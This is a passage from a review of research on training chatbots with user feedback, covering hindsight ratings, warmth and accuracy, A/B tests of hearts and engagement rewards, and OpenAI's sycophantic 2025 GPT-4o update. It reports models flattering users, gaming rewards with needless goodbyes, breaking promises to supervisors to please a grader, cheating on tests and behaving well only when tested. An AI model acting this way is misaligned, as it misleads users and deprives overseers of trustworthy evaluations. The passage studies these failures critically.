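where *b* is what the customer believes about the world and *P* is what the world model predicts. The assistant's words alter *z*. They can therefore raise the immediate value simply by making the customer believe that the television is 8K. In the hindsight value, *z* matters only through what the customer then does, so a false belief brings the assistant no credit. This holds even if the world model is sometimes wrong, provided that its predictions do not depend on what the assistant told the customer.

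Liang and colleagues scored true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television cost $800, buying one for $1,000 scored 0.8. Simulated satisfaction rose throughout training with immediate ratings, but true benefit fell below zero. Both rose with hindsight ratings. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

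The researchers then recruited 200 real people, each of whom used one of the two trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the model after deciding what to buy, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the model again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
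| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had looked only at the first row would have judged the two versions equal. The immediate rating correlated significantly with true benefit among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not among those who used the other version. The rating's validity thus depended on how the assistant had been trained.

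Shopping suits the method unusually well because the consequences were already in a table of specifications. No such table exists for someone thinking of resigning. A world model could show that people without savings often struggle after leaving a job, but not whether this user would find work or come to miss former colleagues. If its predictions about careers were too optimistic, every rater would see the same false good news, and training would build that optimism into the advice even with the incentive to deceive removed.

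A simulated rater also cannot supply a real change of mind. Even the real participants judged an assigned requirement a few minutes later rather than living with a purchase. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so if the assistant had wrongly talked someone out of a good product, that person would never have found out. The same gap would affect advice against resigning. Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may be too crude where causes interact over a long time.

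*CollabLLM* (2025) looks ahead over a shorter period. It scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. A simulated user continues the conversation several times from that reply, and the reward is the average score of the complete conversations:

$$\text{Reward}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} + f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *m*ⱼ is the reply, *t*₁:ⱼ the conversation up to and including it, *f* a simulated continuation, *g* the user's goal and *R*\* the score for a whole conversation. A question from the assistant about savings might be rated poorly by itself because it doesn't help the user yet. Under this reward, it would earn credit if it led to better advice three messages later. The method helps to identify which reply should get the credit, but somebody still has to choose *R*\*. If *R*\* is the user's satisfaction at the end, the assistant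 has a longer conversation in which to please the user, and the reward still doesn't measure how the user fares over the following year.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Developers who want users to like an assistant often make it friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the side effects on five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o make the replies warmer without changing the content, and trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, without using a reward. They then tested the models on questions with known answers rather than on users.

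On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a mistaken belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge.

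Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models performed about as well as the originals or better, which suggested that warmth had caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the control should have been the original replies, without rewriting. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original or the warm replies. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on the four datasets that both teams used, with the result for the original replies first in each cell and the result for the warm replies second.

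| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the unaltered replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. For these models, most of the drop seems to come from the conversations themselves, which are old and unlike the test questions.

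The two studies contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. The cold-style control used much larger models (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) than Shi and colleagues did, and about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any extra training. Cold rewriting may also have improved the replies by making them more direct, in which case comparing cold with warm would overstate the harm of warmth. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would help settle the matter.

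Shi and colleagues also found evidence that warmth was partly to blame. They built a smaller dataset that resembled the test questions and wrote its replies either in a uniformly warm tone or in a tone suited to each subject. Uniform warmth reduced honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points in all three models, and each model did better with the varied tone. In one small experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an actual reward for empathy. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. A single run proves little, but training with a reward is closer to the developer's situation than training on example replies, because the model could find its own way of raising the score.

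### Siding with the grader

In all these experiments, a model might have picked up habits that happened to score well with the grader, meaning whatever process scores its output. It might also have learned to work out what the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's these preferences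 were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

Both copies were then given a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
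|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late in training. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The promise test set the grader against the developer, while another test set the grader against users on harmless matters of coding style. In some documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and in others the preferences were reversed. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preference over the users' during training, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the balance changed comparatively little, so the model had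 not simply become more responsive to any authority.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but was least reliable for the model trained to please users. They also applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For one style preference, the grader's supposed wishes shifted behaviour by an average of 33 points in the original model and 86 points in the cheating model.

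The o3 checkpoints were not the released product, and the experiment covers coding rather than personal advice. Newer models show signs of related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of attention to grading, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

A model of this kind would meet the condition for adversarial Goodhart, in which a second party plans around the measure. It would also weaken the usual check on a reward, which is to test the trained model on a more trusted criterion. If the model detected the test and inferred what the testers wanted, it could pass the test by giving careful advice about resigning, and still give flattering advice wherever it predicted that a thumbs-up would decide its score.

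## Live product tests of reactions and engagement as rewards

A company with a live chatbot can test rewards on its own users, as well as with paid evaluators and simulated users. It can train versions of the chatbot on different rewards, assign them to users at random and measure what those users do. Meta, Chai Research and the coding company Cursor have published A/B tests of this kind. Each company trained partly on users' ordinary behaviour in the product, such as tapping a heart, sending another message or keeping suggested code.

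### Why companies want users' feedback

The companies defend these rewards partly on grounds of validity. In ordinary RLHF, paid experts judge replies by written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta object in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that this optimises preferences defined by researchers, which may differ from those of the product's users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that raters see isolated requests, while users have their own goals, which change during a conversation. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make Cursor's case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, arguing that developers can closely simulate a programmer's computer but not the programmer.

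Users' messages are also cheaper to collect than labels, because their supply grows with the product rather than with the labelling budget. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai called manual ranking slow and expensive in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), and doubted that raters could easily judge how engaging a reply is.

Users' messages also contain feedback other than praise. Jin and colleagues classified messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, while 1.25% expressed satisfaction. This seems like far more feedback than the under 4% of conversations that Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cited, probably because it includes any message that refines or clarifies a request. A small model trained on replies rewritten using such messages followed instructions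 and personal preferences better than comparison models, though only in tests on logged chats.

Users have an advantage over hired raters because they needed the answer themselves. But many know little about the subject, and those who react may differ from the majority who never do.

### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. Han and colleagues chose this reaction because it is clearly positive, common enough to use and associated with users coming back. In a regression that controlled for first-day use, users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. For a user with a 40% chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a 41.9% chance.

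This is a weak justification for a reward, because people who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often. A ten-point difference is also very large, since users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because users seldom reward a refusal.

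They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
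| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | – | about half the baseline | about half the baseline |

A 28% rise means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% interval runs from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

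Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 points is more informative because it implies that a rater would prefer the baseline's reply over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The aggressive version thus got more hearts from users, even though raters were predicted to like it less. The test can't show whether raters misjudge what users want, as the companies argue, or users give hearts for something other than help.

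### Why the model learned to say goodbye

People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The heart may express a view of the whole conversation, but the product attaches it to one message, often a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model was trained on single replies from separate conversations, not on two replies to the same message, so it had little evidence of whether a farewell got a heart for its content or its timing.

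Training then led the model to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. The higher-scoring reply to one user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. This is causal Goodhart, since user satisfaction leads to friendly endings but isn't caused by them.

The extra goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts, however. If they earned hearts at twice the average rate, they added about 2 of the 28 hearts gained per 100,000 messages. Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Cheerfulness is harder to classify as reward hacking than a misplaced goodbye, because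 some users may want it.

Follow-up questions fell just as much in the moderate version, which Han and colleagues list as free of visible reward hacking. Their count includes empty offers such as "How can I help you further?", so part of the loss is harmless. But it would also include useful questions, such as asking someone about to resign how long their savings would last. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two scores, but they have not tested this.

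### Rewarding the next message

Two years earlier, Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, had rewarded nearly the opposite behaviour. Irvine and colleagues trained a small reward model to predict whether the user would send another message. They left the 6-billion-parameter chatbot unchanged, but had it write several replies each time, usually four, and the app showed the one with the highest score. With the best settings, conversations became up to 70% longer.

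They also ran a 30-day test in which separate groups of at least 10,000 new users got replies chosen by different reward models. The table compares each group with users who had no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| send another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

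The reward that produced the longest conversations was the least effective at improving retention. This can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model because people can stay in a session on impulse and later decide not to come back. Users who ask for a different reply are deliberately rejecting the one they got, so a reward model that favours replies unlikely to prompt such requests may come closer to users' considered judgement. Explicit ratings helped less. Users had given 84% of rated messages the top score of four stars, and choosing replies likely to get that score lengthened conversations by a statistically insignificant 1.2%. Chai continued to judge its models by retention and engagement in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024).

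Whether someone writes again also depends on how quickly the reply arrives. In Chai's app, one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found the same effect in 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare chatbots. When the servers happened to be congested, each doubling of the wait for a first answer lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. In Cursor's A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1% and the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, but response times also fell by 10.3%, so some of the extra satisfaction may be due to speed.

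A reward for continuing can also favour provocation. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot to train several classifiers, each of which predicted a different reaction from the user. They then used each classifier to choose among 20 candidate replies. This was an offline study, but it compared the signals on one model:

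| Replies chosen to bring about | Controversial | Unfriendly | Net preference over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (baseline) | 17% | 9% | – |
| any answer from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| a joyful answer of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

Crowdworkers supplied the preferences, and a language model labelled the replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that some replies antagonised people enough to make them respond. Intimacy may also prolong conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Many participants were very heavy users, and the correlation does not show that romance kept them talking. A reward model trained on such logs would still learn to score romantic messages highly.

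### Fifteen versions trained for engagement

Meta tried both reactions and continuation in a product that lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the product's model, all aimed at engagement. Meta developed seven before the launch in July 2024, then ran a 7-day A/B test of each of the next eight against the version then in service.

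Breadth of engagement is the average share of the week's measurement periods in which a user was active. Depth is total engagement per person, counting only people who engaged at all. The last two columns of the table show how often the reward model rated the new version's replies above the old one's, on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's internal testers. Changes in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

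| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (−0.4%) | (+3.5%) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | (+1.4%) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | (+0.05%) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | (+0.4%) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

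The paper says that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but its appendix, the source of these figures, shows that six did, and only four had clear gains on both. Depth alone could also mislead, because if a version drove away light users, the average among the remaining users would rise even if nobody chatted more. Breadth would usually fall in that case, but it rose in versions 11 and 13, so the loss of light users is unlikely to explain their large gains.

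Version 12 is the most instructive. Its reward came mainly from a model that predicted which reply trained annotators would choose as more engaging. On users' prompts, that model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest figure of any version, yet depth of engagement fell. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with an artificial gold standard had therefore occurred at least once with real users. But engagement is itself only a substitute for users' benefit. If engagement had risen while users became worse off, these tests would not have detected it.

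Nie and colleagues concluded that the win rate should stay below 65%. The evidence for that limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on users' prompts and did well. Version 12 differed from them more clearly in how much its two win rates disagreed.

### Four biases in user signals

The researchers also trained models to predict what users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals correlated highly with the main reward model's scores. Nie and colleagues still judged user signals unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

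| Bias | What users do | What a model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer | To give a long answer instead of asking |
| Ending bias | React at the end, among thanks and good wishes | To flatter and say good night |
| Uneven rates of reaction | React positively at different rates in different uses, for example in romantic role-play and in image requests | To recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply |
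| Confounding context | React to the mood of earlier turns | To score that mood instead of the latest reply |

The first two would produce what Han and colleagues saw, fewer questions and more goodbyes. Nie and colleagues link the ending bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Differences in reaction rates between kinds of conversation do no harm while a reward model only compares replies to the same message, because those replies all belong to the same kind. The differences could matter if a model learned to steer people towards the kinds that attract more reactions.

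Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only to help rank candidate replies. Several models wrote replies to users' messages, and the team trained the next version to imitate the best-scoring replies. The two signals could therefore affect which replies the model imitated, but the team did not use reinforcement learning to push the model directly towards higher scores on these signals.

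The tone of replies nevertheless changed. A language model rated 47% of replies as positive in version 1 and 63% in version 8. The share flagged as preachy fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. This may be an improvement, since many users dislike being lectured, but a useful warning, such as one about resigning without savings, could also count as preachy.

Correcting the reward did not always stop the unwanted behavior. When the researchers removed emojis from replies before scoring them, the model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier turns.

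The main reward model was biased towards English. It favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, and the chatbot answered some Hindi prompts in English or added translations that users had not asked for. This is a failure of measurement invariance, since equally good replies scored differently depending on their language. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias and added Hindi examples to the chatbot's training data. On a set of difficult prompts, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. A broader measure suggests that the problem persisted, as replies to Hindi prompts matched the user's language 62% of the time in version 13 and 86% in version 15.

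### Different signals, different habits

The signals had different effects partly because developers applied them differently:

| Product | Signal from users | How developers used it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart | Direct reward, alongside helpfulness and safety | Warmer tone, goodbyes, fewer questions |
| Chai | Another message; no request for a different reply | Choice among replies from an unchanged model | Longer conversations, more returning users |
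| Meta's AI characters | Another message; thumbs-up | Ranking of examples for the model to imitate | More positive tone, mainly under annotators' preferences |
| Cursor | Whether edits last; dissatisfied messages | Direct reward | At one stage, questions in place of risky edits |

Cursor's model changed in the opposite direction from Meta's. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit might fail, and the number of edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward. In Pang and colleagues' study, selecting replies by whether the user answered at all raised the share that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%.

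Rewarding hearts made questions rarer, while rewarding continued conversation or the avoidance of bad edits made them more common. None of these rewards depended on whether the user needed to be asked. If a user was thinking of resigning, an assistant trained on hearts might offer warm wishes, and one trained on the other rewards might ask one more question. Neither would have learned that it should ask about savings because the answer matters to the decision.

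### What random assignment establishes

These tests are strong evidence about cause. Han and colleagues' three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and users were assigned to them at random, so the reward caused the rise in hearts. The users were also real people with their own purposes. The tests of Meta's characters show that particular versions raised engagement but seldom show why, because each version changed several things at once. In version 9, for instance, image generation accounted for a 1.7% gain in breadth.

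An A/B test also compares how people use each model, not just the models' replies. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%. The better model's routine drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder requests. In the second round, it gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the other model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model then succeeds 72% of the time and the worse one 83%, so a test that counted successes would choose the worse model. Conversely, a model can raise its score by steering people towards easy requests. If a warmer tone drew more people into casual chat, which already attracts heart reactions, those reactions would increase even if no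 individual reply were better.

Li also discusses novelty effects, which seven days may be too short to rule out. Chai's 30-day test is better in this respect. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the heart-trained versions came back more often. If their regression measures hearts as a share of messages, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of returning, which is far too small to notice.

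The companies' tests counted reactions, messages, lasting edits and return visits, but none of the companies reports measuring how users fared, such as whether they slept well, kept their friends or regretted a decision. Retention can't be used to measure these outcomes without separate evidence that it tracks them. After a Belgian user's death in 2023, one of Chai's founders said the company's own work had made its model "more emotional, fun and engaging", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That death alone cannot show that this work was to blame, and the published tests include no data that would show whether it harmed or helped other users.

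The hardest part of such a study is getting groups of users who differ only by chance, and an A/B test already provides them. Some months later, the company could contact a sample from each group and ask those who had sought advice about leaving a job what they did and how it turned out. It could then compare hearts and return visits with those answers.

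## Deployed assistants observed: the 2025 ChatGPT update and conversation logs

A favourable A/B test can mislead the company that runs it. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. The company then explained what it had measured and missed.

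### The update as OpenAI describes it

The main account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update to GPT-4o, the company tested many small changes to training separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The weights on these signals shaped the model's behaviour.

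The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse.

Offline tests and the A/B test of the combined model generally looked good. Some of the expert testers who talk at length to each new model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI relied on the test results despite the testers'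 unease and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behaviour problems, including problems with personality, can now block a release on the testers' judgement alone, even when A/B tests look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy and to run early trials of some releases with volunteers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

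### "HH" and the return rate

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and sent the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to A/B testing. The standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

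OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures in its account but does not say that return rates influenced the decision. The company does confirm that it monitors return rates, and a spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This treats engagement as a measure of value, but the return rate would also rise if people came back for the flattery.

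The two accounts also differ about the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the shift to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI wrote instead that each of the changes may have played a part, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours more agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the Times, these included the version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. GG was in service when OpenAI tested HH, so the A/B test probably compared a flattering model with a more flattering one. Such a test could not show whether users would have preferred a less flattering model than GG.

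Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, doubts that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. People who train models' behaviour at several companies had told him that they were not considering user retention. Both this and the Times account can be true, because those who train a model may not be those who choose which version to release. Choosing the candidate with the best return rate is best-of-*n* sampling applied to whole models, and it favours engagement even if nobody trained for it.

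### Why the launch tests agreed with the reward

OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then used them again as a measure in the A/B test. A good score showed that training had raised the ratings, whether by helping users or by flattering them. The other A/B measures, side-by-side preferences and usage, were more independent, but they also record what users like at the time. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement among measures this similar is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

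Only the expert testers, who used a quite different method, disagreed. Still, one case does not show that testers should always overrule the numbers, and OpenAI does not say how often the testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well.

The case also does not show that most users came to dislike the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated it, and OpenAI's post-mortem gives no ratings from after the launch. People may have learned something from the public complaints that users in the A/B test could not know. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". People who saw that reply had reason to give less weight to the model's praise for other business plans. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model's behaviour fell short of the company's expectations, and it did not report measuring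 any loss of welfare.

Lambert raises the possibility that the updated model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, a thumbs-up could be reasonable evidence that a spreadsheet formula is good but poor evidence that advice about resigning is good, and averaging the ratings over all conversations would hide this difference.

OpenAI released several changes together, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. There may be no single answer, because the changes may have caused the problem only in combination. Suppose earlier training gave flattery a net penalty of 0.4 points, and the thumbs reward and the other changes each added 0.25 points in its favour. Either addition alone would leave a penalty of 0.15, so separate tests would find nothing wrong. Together they would turn the penalty into a bonus of 0.1,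 and removing either would solve the problem. OpenAI could measure the thumbs reward's effect by training the same model with and without it and testing both for sycophancy on the same prompts, but its post-mortem reports no such comparison.

There is still reason to suspect the thumbs reward. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model on single rated replies, as Meta did with hearts, and thinks this reward was easy to over-optimise. He also quotes John Schulman, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. That complicates the advice of Thomas and colleagues, who put most trust in assessors who needed the information themselves. The user who is thinking of resigning knows best whether a reply addressed the problem, but is also the most likely to enjoy hearing that resigning would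 be brave.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o well before the April update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The researchers used an algorithm to find recurring topics and a language model to label the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. In the researchers' fitted trends, both topics began to climb on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

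The match with that date is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dai and colleagues allowed the trends to change direction only on the dates of twelve major releases. ChatGPT also gained a memory feature in April 2024, and their analysis would probably have dated a rise that began then to the GPT-4o release. The researchers make no formal claim about cause.

They also asked whether anyone could have noticed the change as it happened. They designed a statistical test that checks posts as they arrive and applied it to the old data. It would have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the April update, but only if somebody had already chosen therapy as a topic to watch. When the test instead used topics that the algorithm had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it raised no alert.

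A rise in such posts does not show harm. About a fifth of the posts about therapy alone told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People post about what moves or surprises them, so the share of posts on a topic does not reliably show how many people use ChatGPT that way.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. During the following week, 1,332 posts on the forum expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30%) involved emotional engagement, whereas OpenAI's economists had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social and emotional topics. Dai and colleagues see the gap as a sign of how much these uses matter to people. It must also partly reflect who complains, since people who have lost a confidant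 have more reason to post than people whose spreadsheet help has changed slightly.

OpenAI relented within days and kept GPT-4o available to paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez converts this to about 100,000 people, but if hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT daily, as the Times reported, the number was at least 200,000. The percentage also understates the model's appeal among those who could choose it, because most users did not pay and so did not have that choice.

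Users protested again and, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), described GPT-4o as a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". Many had used the model for months and had tried the alternative, so their preference was not impulsive and is good evidence that they valued the model. By then, GPT-4o was no longer the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

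The protests also show a weakness in OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These users were very satisfied over the long term, but that did not establish whether the model was good for them. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, while others could grieve for it as they would for a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Neither the protests nor these cases show how common benefit or harm was, or whether the model caused it.

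*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment to a model also makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Reports of a return to user signals

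In a December 2025 memo, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that the memo referred to user signals, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on comparisons between two replies, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

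If the report is accurate, users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o through more than the thumbs reward. Comparisons avoid one fault of thumbs ratings, because both replies answer the same message at the same point in the conversation, but a user may still prefer the more flattering reply. The article also reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This is useful discriminant evidence because it suggests that the signals measured something other than capability.

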